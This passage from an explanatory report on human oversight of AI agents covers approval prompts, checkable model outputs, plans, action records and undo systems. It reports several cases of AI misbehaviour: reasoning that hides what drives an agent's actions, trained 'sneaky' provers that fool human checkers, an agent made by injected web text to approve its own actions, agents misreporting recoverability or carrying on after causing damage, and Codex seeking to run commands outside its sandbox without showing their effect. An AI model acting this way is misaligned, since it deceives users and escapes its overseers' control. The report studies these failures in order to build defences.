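The three designs more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The designs didn't improve results overall, which implies that people lost nearly as much by ignoring good advice as they gained by resisting bad advice. A company could still benefit from such designs if a wrong deletion does far more harm than a needless delay.

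Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so their results don't show whether a manager should write down her view first or simply wait. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that lets its staff choose their own approval screen may end up with the one least likely to help them catch the AI's errors. The gains also went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

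The experiment took about fifteen minutes and nothing important depended on the answers. It can't show whether people would keep thinking first after months of prompts, or whether they would start typing any answer to get past the screen.

### Training a model to write answers people can check

These experiments changed the screen around an answer. Kirchner and colleagues, who did their research at OpenAI, tried to make the answer itself easier to check. They trained models on school maths problems with known answers, in repeated rounds:

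1. A smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether solutions are correct. It practises on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns the most reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns the most for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
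3. The verifier trains again, now on subtler errors.

The method aims for two conditions, completeness and soundness. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for a solution z to a problem x. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and v(x, z) = 1 for each of its solutions. Soundness means that v(x, z) = 0 for every wrong solution that any prover of the same type could write. Real models don't fully meet either condition, so the researchers looked for progress towards both.

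Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to people who had limited time to check them. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though the prover, the model that writes the solutions, had trained only with a smaller model. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to check. The researchers call the accuracy lost by training for legibility a "legibility tax". Bainbridge had anticipated this loss for computers whose decisions people must check.

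People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the same training produced a model that was better at fooling them. The method also needs problems with known answers. A company could build a small set from past deletions that it later had to reverse, but it would have far fewer examples than there are solved problems in school maths.

People may be able to check a model's answer without having a truthful account of how the model reached it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which a model's written reasoning didn't reflect what had driven its actions, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. Written reasoning is still worth searching for signs of trouble, since a model sometimes writes down a bad intention or a mistaken assumption, but finding none is weak evidence that an action is safe. The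 manager is better off with facts that don't depend on the agent's explanation, such as a count of the matching accounts taken directly from the database.

### Plans before work starts

A plan lists the steps an agent intends to take, usually in ordinary language. It comes early enough for the user to correct a misunderstanding with little effort, and it is shorter than a record of everything the agent later does. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans they see, but that rate doesn't show whether they find the flaws in a plan.

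*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested ways to involve people in an AI assistant's plans and actions. In the experiment, 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. Three of the assistant's plans were sound and three were flawed. The researchers randomly assigned people to edit the plan, approve or correct each action as the assistant carried it out, do both, or do neither.

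Most people trusted the flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit them, only 3% to 21% said they distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and the group. The plans were well organised and covered most of what the task required, so they looked right. Being able to edit plans or approve actions did not make people's trust more accurate.

The table shows how often three of the tasks, and all six together, ended with the correct result.

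| Task | Neither | Edited the plan | Approved each action | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarm | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions in one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped the other. People who could edit the plan could have fixed this by splitting the step, but few did. The alarm plan was already correct, and some people made it worse by editing it. The trip plan was also correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which people could catch only by checking its actions.

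The overall differences were too small to be reliable. Involving people in planning or execution helped where the system had made a mistake at that stage, but could do harm where it hadn't. It also took more mental effort and made people less confident. Lower confidence would have been useful if it had been concentrated on the flawed plans.

Of the 717 cases where the plan was fully correct, 235 (33%) still ended in the wrong result, mostly because the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Similarly, the manager could rightly approve "delete accounts inactive for two years", and the agent's code could still handle blank dates wrongly.

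The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's agents use. Newer agents probably write better plans and carry them out more reliably. People would then have fewer flaws to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse, though the remaining flaws might be harder to see. The tasks were also simulated, with only a few pence at stake for each correct result.

He et al. suggest, but did not test, showing the predicted action beside each step of the assistant's plan so that people can see what an edit would change. In the currency task, this would have shown a single transaction beside a step that described two.

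### What a knowledgeable user adds

Microsoft researchers combined several of these forms in Magentic-UI, a prototype agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The user edits and accepts a plan before the agent starts. She can watch the agent's browser, take control of it, and read a record of each step afterwards. The agent can also stop to ask her a question.

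To measure what a user could contribute, the researchers had a language model play the user on 162 test questions. The agent completed 30.3% of them alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each one, although it asked for help on only 10% of the questions. With a simulated user who had no notes but ran on a stronger model, it completed 42.6%.

This suggests that a little help from the user can improve an agent's results a lot when the user knows something the agent doesn't. The manager has such knowledge if she remembers that telephone customers never log in. But the simulated users never got tired or distracted, and the one with notes sometimes revealed the answer. The simulated users also supplied an answer when the agent had none, which the user with notes did on 18% of the questions. So some of the gain came from the user doing the task, and the result shows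 little about whether real people notice an agent's mistakes.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for an hour to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices, all at the same time. Many edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences, and found this easy. Several thought the plans were wordy. The researchers noticed that the agent often did more within a step than the plan described, so even someone who had read the plan carefully wouldn't have known everything the agent would do.

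### Records of what the agent did

A record lets people check an agent's work without watching it, and several participants in the Magentic-UI study said they wanted to leave tasks running in the background. To keep the record manageable, Magentic-UI folded each finished step under a heading that users could open. Many participants still found long histories overwhelming and asked for more visual summaries. They particularly liked screenshots of what the agent had seen at important moments, though two found them repetitive.

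Some participants noticed a problem and did nothing about it. One realised that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that it had returned five recipes when there were six, and decided that five was probably enough. That choice may be sensible for recipes, but both cases show that people may not act on a problem even when a legible record lets them see it. The study had only 12 participants, so it can't show how common this is.

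A summary is quicker to read than a full record, but it can leave out an important action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions. A program could do some of this checking. For example, it could detect that an agent reported deleting 9,400 accounts when the database log shows 12,400, though the log wouldn't show that 3,000 of the customers were active.

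### Previews and approval requests

A preview shows what an action would change before the action runs. For instance, the company could run the agent's rule as a search and list the accounts it matches. The manager could then judge the command by its effects, which she can understand even if she can't read code. In a fuller version proposed by He and colleagues, an assistant first carries out a whole task in simulation, and people check the results before deciding whether to step in. The closest test of a preview was the small study of an approval screen that combined each action with earlier ones. It left unclear whether people made fewer unsafe approvals.

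A preview can only show what is in the data, so a search for recent payments will miss imported customers whose payment history is still in another system. Previews can also go out of date. If the manager approves a rule at nine o'clock and the import finishes at ten, the agent may delete 3,000 accounts that weren't in the preview. The company can prevent this by limiting her approval to the accounts on the list she saw.

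A preview also needs the user's attention, so the agent shouldn't show one for every small action. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before taking an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with actions that never are, such as scrolling. A language model decides whether to ask about possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button.

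Half of the participants thought the agent didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, but they did want to approve payments and emails. Three were annoyed that the agent asked them to approve a new plan right after they had requested the change. Four wanted the option to change the agent's next action, as well as to approve or refuse it.

The agent must also be unable to answer its own approval requests. In a test version with the safeguards switched off, Mozannar and colleagues used malicious text on a web page to make the agent log in to its own control screen and approve its own actions. With the safeguards on, none of their 24 attack scenarios worked.

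### Remedies for inattentive reviewers

Even a well-designed prompt works only if the person reading it is alert. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that oversight wears down the people who do it, and they list changes that developers and employers could make, though they didn't test them. The table shows five of these changes applied to the customer records, with the evidence described so far.

| Remedy | What the company would do | Evidence |
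|---|---|---|
| Record one's own view first | Ask the manager how many accounts she expects to lose before showing her the number | Tested on meal choices, where it was one of three designs that reduced reliance on bad advice |
| Batch review | Show her one grouped list at the end of the day instead of sixty prompts | A proposal |
| Planted errors | Add known bad deletions to her queue and count how many she stops | Anthropic's experiment used this to measure reviewers, not to improve them |
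| Rotation | Have her swap tasks with a colleague every few weeks | A proposal |
| Practice without AI | Have her pick out inactive accounts herself each quarter | A proposal; studies of doctors disagree about whether skill fades |

The evidence is strongest for having people record their own view before they see the AI's, and that would suit this case. If the manager wrote down that she expected about 9,000 deletions, the same as last time, the agent's figure of 12,400 would stand out. Without her own estimate, she might accept it. The method is less useful when she has no basis for a guess.

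Batch review would interrupt the reviewer less often and let her compare related accounts. But a long list can hide an unusual account, so the company would have to group the accounts by what might be wrong with them. It would also have to delay the deletions until she had seen the list.

If the manager misses several planted errors, the company could give her a break or more training. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she may learn to spot the tests and still miss real mistakes. The company also has to make sure a planted deletion can't run even if she approves it.

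The paper also suggests tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each approval, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. It acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge staff performance. A measure can also stop working once people know about it. If the company praises managers who spend two minutes on each prompt, some will leave the prompt open while they do something else.

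Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also concede that users may dislike systems that slow them down, citing the meal experiment. That dislike matters more with agents than with meal advice, because many people can switch an agent's prompts off. An employer can require the slower design for irreversible actions, but staff are more likely to accept it if they rarely see it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend removing productivity targets that penalise careful checking. People who must clear many prompts quickly have a reason to click "allow", whatever the screen shows.

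### Rewriting the approval prompt

Suppose the agent asks the manager to approve this command:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE COALESCE(last_login, '1900-01-01') < '2024-10-01';`

The prompt shows exactly what the agent will do, but there is a mistake in the middle of the command. It replaces every blank login date with 1 January 1900, which makes those customers look inactive. A programmer might notice this, but the manager probably won't, and nothing else on the screen would make her suspicious.

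A more legible prompt could read:

> **Delete 12,400 customer accounts?** The last run deleted 9,150.
>
> **Last login over two years ago:** 9,400 accounts. Of these, 310 have paid in the last ninety days. *Show five examples.*
>
> **No login date:** 3,000 accounts, all from the company we bought. Their payment history is not in this database. *Show five examples.*
>
> **Recovery:** You can restore these accounts for 30 days. After that, the deletion is permanent.
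>
> **Please check:** The rule treats a missing login date as "never logged in". Is that true of the imported customers?
>
> *Delete only the 9,090 accounts with no exceptions / Change the rule / Cancel*

This version puts the affected records first, with the previous total for comparison. It separates the two groups most likely to contain mistakes, gives the recovery period, and ends with a question the manager can answer from what she knows about the business. The choices let her approve the clear cases without approving the doubtful ones. There is no button for deleting all 12,400, so she would have to deal with the exceptions first.

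The company shouldn't let the agent write all of this. A fixed program can count the accounts, compare the total with the last run and flag missing dates. The recovery period should come from the backup system, since Replit's agent was wrong about whether its user could get his data back. The assumption is harder to include, because an agent can't report an assumption it hasn't identified. A rule that flags any blank field used in a deletion would catch this case but miss others. The prompt also has no line for open warranty claims, and a manager who sees a tidy list of exceptions may assume it is complete.

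Reading this prompt might take a minute, which is reasonable for one batch of 12,400 accounts but too long for sixty prompts a day.

Nobody has tested this prompt. The company could do so by randomly giving reviewers either the command or the new version, with 50 planted errors for each and a larger number of ordinary deletions. A test of that size would clearly show a rise in the catch rate from 20% to 60%, but a rise from 20% to 30% could easily be chance. Some of the planted errors should be kinds the prompt doesn't list, such as a customer with an open warranty claim. The company should also count how many correct deletions reviewers refuse, because a prompt full of warnings could raise the catch rate just by making them refuse more deletions overall.

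## Tests of systems that make actions reversible

According to the rewritten approval prompt, the manager has 30 days to restore the accounts. Somebody has to build a system that can restore them, even when the agent makes a mistake nobody predicted. In 2026 researchers tested several ways of doing this, mostly on files, small databases and simulated services.

### What makes an action reversible

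Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call an action *a* reversible if another action, *a*⁻¹, restores the state that existed before it:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here exec(*a*) is the change that *a* makes, ∘ means "after", and id means no change. Doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ therefore has the same result as doing nothing. Setting a flag on a customer's record and then clearing it fits the definition.

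Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's context from the world. The context is the agent's working record of the task, such as the user's request and the results of its searches. Developers can always roll it back by deleting the latest part. The world includes files, databases and other people's inboxes, and often can't be rolled back. If an agent emails a customer and its developer then rolls back the context, the customer still has the email, but the agent has no record of sending it.

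They sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world.

| Class | Effect on the world | Example from the paper | The customer-records agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None | Reading a file | Searches for accounts with no recent login |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | Marks an account as inactive |
| Compensable | Nothing restores the earlier state, but a later action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | Tells a customer that her account is closed, then sends a correction |
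| Irreversible | No later action makes up for it, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting unique data without a backup | Erases the only copy of a payment history |

The paper confusingly uses "idempotent" to mean only actions that leave the world unchanged. The word usually describes any action that has no further effect when repeated, such as deleting a file.

An action's class also depends on what somebody saved beforehand. Deleting a file is irreversible if no copy exists and reversible if one does.

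Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken an action that conflicts with what the user wants, some loss is unavoidable. If the action is compensable, somebody has to cover the compensation, and if it is irreversible, the user can't get everything she asked for. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so we learn little about agents from it. But it does imply that a better model can't avoid these losses, so developers have to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

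The paper also scores each task by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. This is a crude measure of risk because it doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. A task with nine reversible tools and one that erases records scores 0.9 whether the agent erases records once or at every step. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible is more informative because it is based on the calls agents made.

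In a test of the value of undoing work, a language model planned events, arranged travel and published reports using simulated tools. Partway through, the user changed the request in a way that conflicted with something the model had already done. The tested method finds the earliest conflicting action, undoes the work from there and keeps everything before it. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5. The method averaged 3.07, close to the 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again, but it discarded only 0.8 steps per run instead of 11.4.

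This would make it easier for a person to correct an agent while it works. However, an agent that continued without undoing anything still scored 2.78, and with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, the method's advantage over continuing almost disappeared. The tools were also simulated, so the test can't measure how often a real cancellation would fail.

### Five ways to keep an undo available

Before an agent acts, the system can take a snapshot, which is a copy of the current state, and restore it if something goes wrong. For recovery to work, the snapshot has to include everything the action could change, last until it is needed, and be stored where the agent can't delete it. Many programmers rely on Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of their code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that Git misses files outside the project and any that the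 user has told it to ignore. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can erase.

Restoring files from a snapshot doesn't roll back the agent's context. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both to the same checkpoint and keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts, so the agent can avoid repeating them. Restoring the context without also reversing the agent's effects on the world can be dangerous, because an agent that has lost its record of a payment may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes ACRFence, a system that logs irreversible effects to prevent such repeats. This works only if the system recognises an effect as irreversible.

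The agent can also work on a copy. The user compares the copy with the original, then either applies the changes to the original or discards them. The system has to preserve the original and record every change. Working on a copy protects the original only until the user applies the changes, and it doesn't protect anything else the agent can reach, such as a live payment service. If a colleague edits the original before the user applies the changes, those edits may be overwritten.

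With soft deletion, the system hides a record and marks it as deleted, and a separate purge erases it later. The system has to log the date, the record's earlier status and the rule that selected it, so that someone can find and restore every record a bad rule caught. Recovery fails if the purge runs before anybody notices the mistake. Hiding a record can also trigger changes elsewhere that unhiding it won't reverse. For example, a billing program that treats hidden accounts as closed may cancel their standing orders.

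Delayed execution holds an action in a queue, or outbox, for a set time or until it passes a check. The queue has to store the complete action and give someone a way to cancel it. Once the system sends an email, the delay offers no protection. A delay doesn't help if nobody looks at the queue, and it does harm if it holds up an urgent security warning. An agent can't delay an action whose result it needs for its next step, such as a booking that returns a reference number.

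Compensating actions are for work that takes effect in stages. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem described a method for databases called the Saga pattern:

1. Divide a long job into steps that each take effect separately.
2. Give each step a compensating action.
3. Record each completed step, with the details its compensating action will need.
4. If a later step fails, run the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

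The reverse order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent merges two duplicate customer accounts by creating a new one and then moving their orders into it. To undo this, it has to move the orders back before it deletes the new account, or it may delete the orders too.

### Sagas for AI agents

*SagaLLM* (2025) adapts this pattern to groups of agents that plan a job together. Its system records which operations depend on which, so it can work out what to compensate when one fails. It also keeps a record, separate from the agents' conversation, of the reasons for each decision and the conditions for undoing it, because language models lose track of such details over a long session.

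*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that SagaLLM has a language model generate the compensating actions when it sets up the job. The recovery plan can therefore contain the same kinds of mistake as the original plan. Compensation can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a hotel refusing to cancel a booking. A company then needs a person to take over, with a record of which steps have been undone.

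STRATUS uses agents to detect, diagnose and try to repair faults in cloud computing services. Before each repair attempt, the system saves a checkpoint, then records each action it takes. It measures how severe the fault is, and if the repair fails, an "undo agent" reverses the recorded actions, starting with the latest. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, reports that STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two standard tests.

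A reliable undo could explain part of that gain, because an agent can safely try a second repair if the first leaves no damage. But the comparison was between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the undo. The safeguard also depends on how well severity is measured, because a repair that stops the alarms but corrupts data could look like a success.

Few other agent systems in the research literature can reverse what they do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 covered any kind of rollback, the fewest for any capability, while 269 covered retrieving stored information.

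Even the count of 27 may be too favourable, because it combines systems that correct an agent's own memory with others that undo a half-finished job or reverse an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues say the last kind is rarer still. On the other hand, they describe their collection as a map of the field, not a full census. Ordinary databases and backup programs have also offered rollback for decades, and an agent's developer can use them without publishing a paper.

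### What 290 reports of damaged files show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, the agent had caused confirmed harm. The rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses found before they caused damage.

The researchers traced each report to one or more causes. Flaws in the software that runs the agent's commands contributed to 218 reports, the model's own mistakes to 168, and problems with user review to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user what would happen, so at least six involved both.

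A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Blocking dangerous commands by name also works badly, because an agent that can't use the usual delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python.

Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took a lot of effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. In 42% of these cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, so a backup of the project alone would not have covered it.

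In 83% of the cases that recorded when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed it immediately. The true share is probably lower, because people can't report damage they haven't noticed, so this figure supports a short recovery period less strongly than it seems to. In 68% of the cases that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, which made agents a poor source of warnings.

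### A filesystem that holds changes for review

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS to address these problems. A filesystem is the part of a computer's software that stores and retrieves files, so it can observe what a command does to them however the agent wrote the command. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command, and YoloFS stores the resulting changes separately, leaving the user's real files untouched.
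2. After each command, it takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
4. If a command tries to open a file that might be private, such as a password file, YoloFS stops and asks the user first.
5. At the end, the user reviews all the remaining changes, then commits or discards them. The agent can't do either.

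The fourth step covers actions that can't be undone, such as an agent reading a password. The permission request names the file instead of showing a command, so the user can judge it without understanding code. The user's answer can also become a rule that applies to any command that later tries to open that file.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program for tidying code also deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user before going ahead in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks, though nobody had told it to look for destructive changes.

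In the other three, the agent treated the damage as part of the task. In one of these, a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. YoloFS kept these changes out of the real files, so a user could still have rejected them.

The researchers didn't test whether a user would catch the three changes that the agent had judged harmless. A user who reads a long list at the end of a session could easily agree with the agent. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so any unexpected deletion stood out, whereas a real session might change hundreds of files. YoloFS gives the user a much better chance to catch a mistake than an ordinary prompt does, but she still has to notice the mistakes that look reasonable.

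On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or moving a file, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS cut the average number of times the agent needed the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, but on the tasks with hidden damage it asked for permission to run the command outside its protected area without showing what the command would do.

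YoloFS protects only files on the user's computer. It can't hold back a change to a company's online customer database, though a database could use the same method.

### Rating tools by how easily people can undo them

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five "Reversibility Classes" for deciding which actions need approval. R0 actions change nothing, and R1 actions can be fully undone. R2 actions can be compensated for at a known, limited cost. R3 actions need another person, an outside process or an open-ended amount of effort to repair, and R4 actions are irreversible. By default, the paper's software requests approval for actions in R2 and above.

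They rated 536 tools that agents can connect to and put 333 of them in R0. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 as irreversible. These counts describe the tools available, not how often agents use them.

These ratings are drafts that the two researchers produced with help from AI. One of them then reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and settled on a rating for 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had placed in R1, but the reviewer put only two tools in that class. This is worrying because R1 is the class in which an agent may change things without asking. The paper is a preprint, and nobody has independently confirmed the ratings.

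To test the approach, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, 949 contained malicious instructions planted for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47. They compared a simple rule, which requires approval before any action that changes something, with a guard that also requires approval before an agent that has read data contacts an unapproved destination.

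| | Read/write rule | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks where it would have asked first | 18 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Approval prompts in 1,209 harmless runs | 1,895 | 1,904 |

The guard covers 11 more attacks, with nine more prompts. It covers those 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, which is sensible because an agent can put stolen data in the address it requests. If the guard treated these visits as ordinary reading, it would also cover only 18 attacks.

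The replay counts requests for approval, and a person could still have approved the attack. If reviewers stopped 13.6% of the attacks they were asked about, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, they would stop about four of the 29 with the guard and two or three with the simpler rule. The guard also doesn't reduce approval fatigue, because both designs request approval about 1.6 times in an average harmless run.

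### Refusing whatever has no way back

A stricter approach is to block any action that the agent can't reverse. Kang and colleagues built POLAR to do this for agents in customer service. An expert first writes down which of the agent's tools undo which others, and how much each undo loses, such as a cancellation fee. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches this list for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change. It gives each step *u* a score φ(*u*) from 0 to 1, and the whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step:

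φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

A perfect undo scores up to 1, an undo that loses something scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete undo sequence or if the score is below 0.80. It doesn't carry out the undo, so a high score doesn't prove that recovery would work.

The researchers tested six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks and scored how well each model completed them on a scale from 0 to 1. POLAR improved the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18. Most retail scores fell, one of them from 0.455 to 0.213. In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want.

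The airline gains may not come from the search for an undo. In a further test with one model, the researchers removed most of the list, so that POLAR refused nearly every change. The model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak model may do less damage on these tasks if it makes fewer changes.

POLAR's retail results suggest that reversibility should not be the only test. A better undo reduces the loss from a wrong action, but it doesn't help the company judge how likely an action is to be wrong. A refund the customer requested can be correct even if it is hard to reverse. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to check or delay an action, but not to forbid it.

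### What an undo cannot reach

Undo fails for some of the worst mistakes. A company can't take back a message that someone has read, and it may never recover a payment that the recipient has spent. Waghmare and Sufi accept this limit and count an action as fully restorable only if the system recorded the earlier state completely, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

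Compensation can limit the harm in some of these cases. If an agent leaks a password, the company can change it so that the leaked copy stops working, but it can't change a customer's medical history. For such actions, people have to rely on controls that apply beforehand, such as keeping the data out of the agent's reach, holding outgoing messages or asking for approval. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly concludes that recovery systems don't remove the need to deal with effects that have already reached outside services.

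This objection identifies a limit of undo, but it doesn't justify requiring approval for every action. If an agent can reverse most of its actions, its user has fewer approval prompts to read and more time for the important ones.

Later changes cause a less obvious problem. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, sometimes followed by another person's edit, and then tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. They got the same results with all four versions of the file.

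| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nothing else has changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Also erases the later edit | Stops and changes nothing | Undoes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Someone edited the same line | Also erases the later edit | Stops and changes nothing | Stops and changes nothing |

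The snapshot restored the original file exactly every time, but in two of the three situations this destroyed somebody's work. The same thing happened in a database when somebody added a row to a table the agent had created. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state and erased the new row.

The formal definition misses this because it assumes that nothing happens between an action and its undo. If a colleague makes a change *b* in between, the company wants her change to survive:

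*a*⁻¹ ∘ *b* ∘ *a* ≡ *b*

This holds if *a* and *b* don't affect each other, as with edits to separate paragraphs. If they do, a person may have to decide what the result should be.

For the customer records, the safest method in these tests was a conditional undo, which reverses a change only if the record still contains what the agent wrote. Suppose the agent marks an account as inactive and the customer then updates her address. Copying back the whole record would restore her old address, but a conditional undo of the status field alone would keep the new address. In the database tests, this method restored the right values when someone had changed a different row, and did nothing when someone had changed the row the agent wrote to. The tests used only a few small examples, and none had two people writing at exactly the same moment.

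### Deleting the customer records in stages

The records company can combine these techniques so that only the last step is irreversible. The agent gets permission to search for accounts and hide them, but not to erase anything, change the backups or email customers.

1. **Snapshot.** A backup program copies the 12,400 selected accounts, along with their orders, standing orders and warranty claims. It restores a few of them to a test database to make sure that the copy works. The company keeps this copy until the purge.
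2. **Soft delete.** The agent hides the accounts and records the date, the rule and each account's earlier status. Standing orders and warranty claims continue as before. A fixed program sends each customer a notice with the purge date and a telephone number to call.
3. **Waiting period.** The accounts stay hidden for 30 days or until the next billing cycle has passed, whichever is longer. A login attempt, payment or complaint restores the account automatically, through a conditional undo. If more than a set number of accounts in one group come back, the program stops the purge for the whole group.
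4. **Sample check.** A clerk compares some of the remaining accounts with a second source, such as telephone records or the payment system of the company it bought.
5. **Purge.** The manager sees how many accounts came back, why they did, and what the clerk found. If she approves, the system erases the accounts on the list she saw, together with their snapshot. If she doesn't answer, they stay hidden.

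Under this procedure, the company could still restore all 3,000 imported accounts when the first complaint arrived on day twenty. That complaint alone might not stop the purge, but payments from other imported customers probably would, if the company connected those customers' old payment system to the check.

A small random sample can miss rare errors. If the clerk picks 20 accounts at random and 3,000 of the 12,400 are wrong, she has a better than 99% chance of picking at least one wrong account. If only 124 are wrong, the chance is 18%, and she would need to check about 300 accounts to raise it to 95%. It makes more sense to sample the unusual groups separately and to check all 310 accounts with recent payments. She also needs the second source to recognise which accounts are wrong.

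The manager makes one decision per batch, at the point where a mistake would become permanent. The soft deletion doesn't need her approval, because a reliable undo makes reviewing it much less useful. The delay also gives her information that nobody had at the start.

Hiding accounts before deleting them can still lock active customers out for weeks until someone restores their accounts, so the company should check for recent payments and missing dates before it hides anything. The company also still holds the hidden records, so a long waiting period may break data protection law if a customer has asked it to erase her data. Her request needs a separate, faster process.

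Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. The company could start by adding some invented customers to each batch. Some would make a payment during the waiting period to test whether the system restores them. Others would have an open warranty claim and do nothing to test whether the clerk or the manager notices them before the purge.
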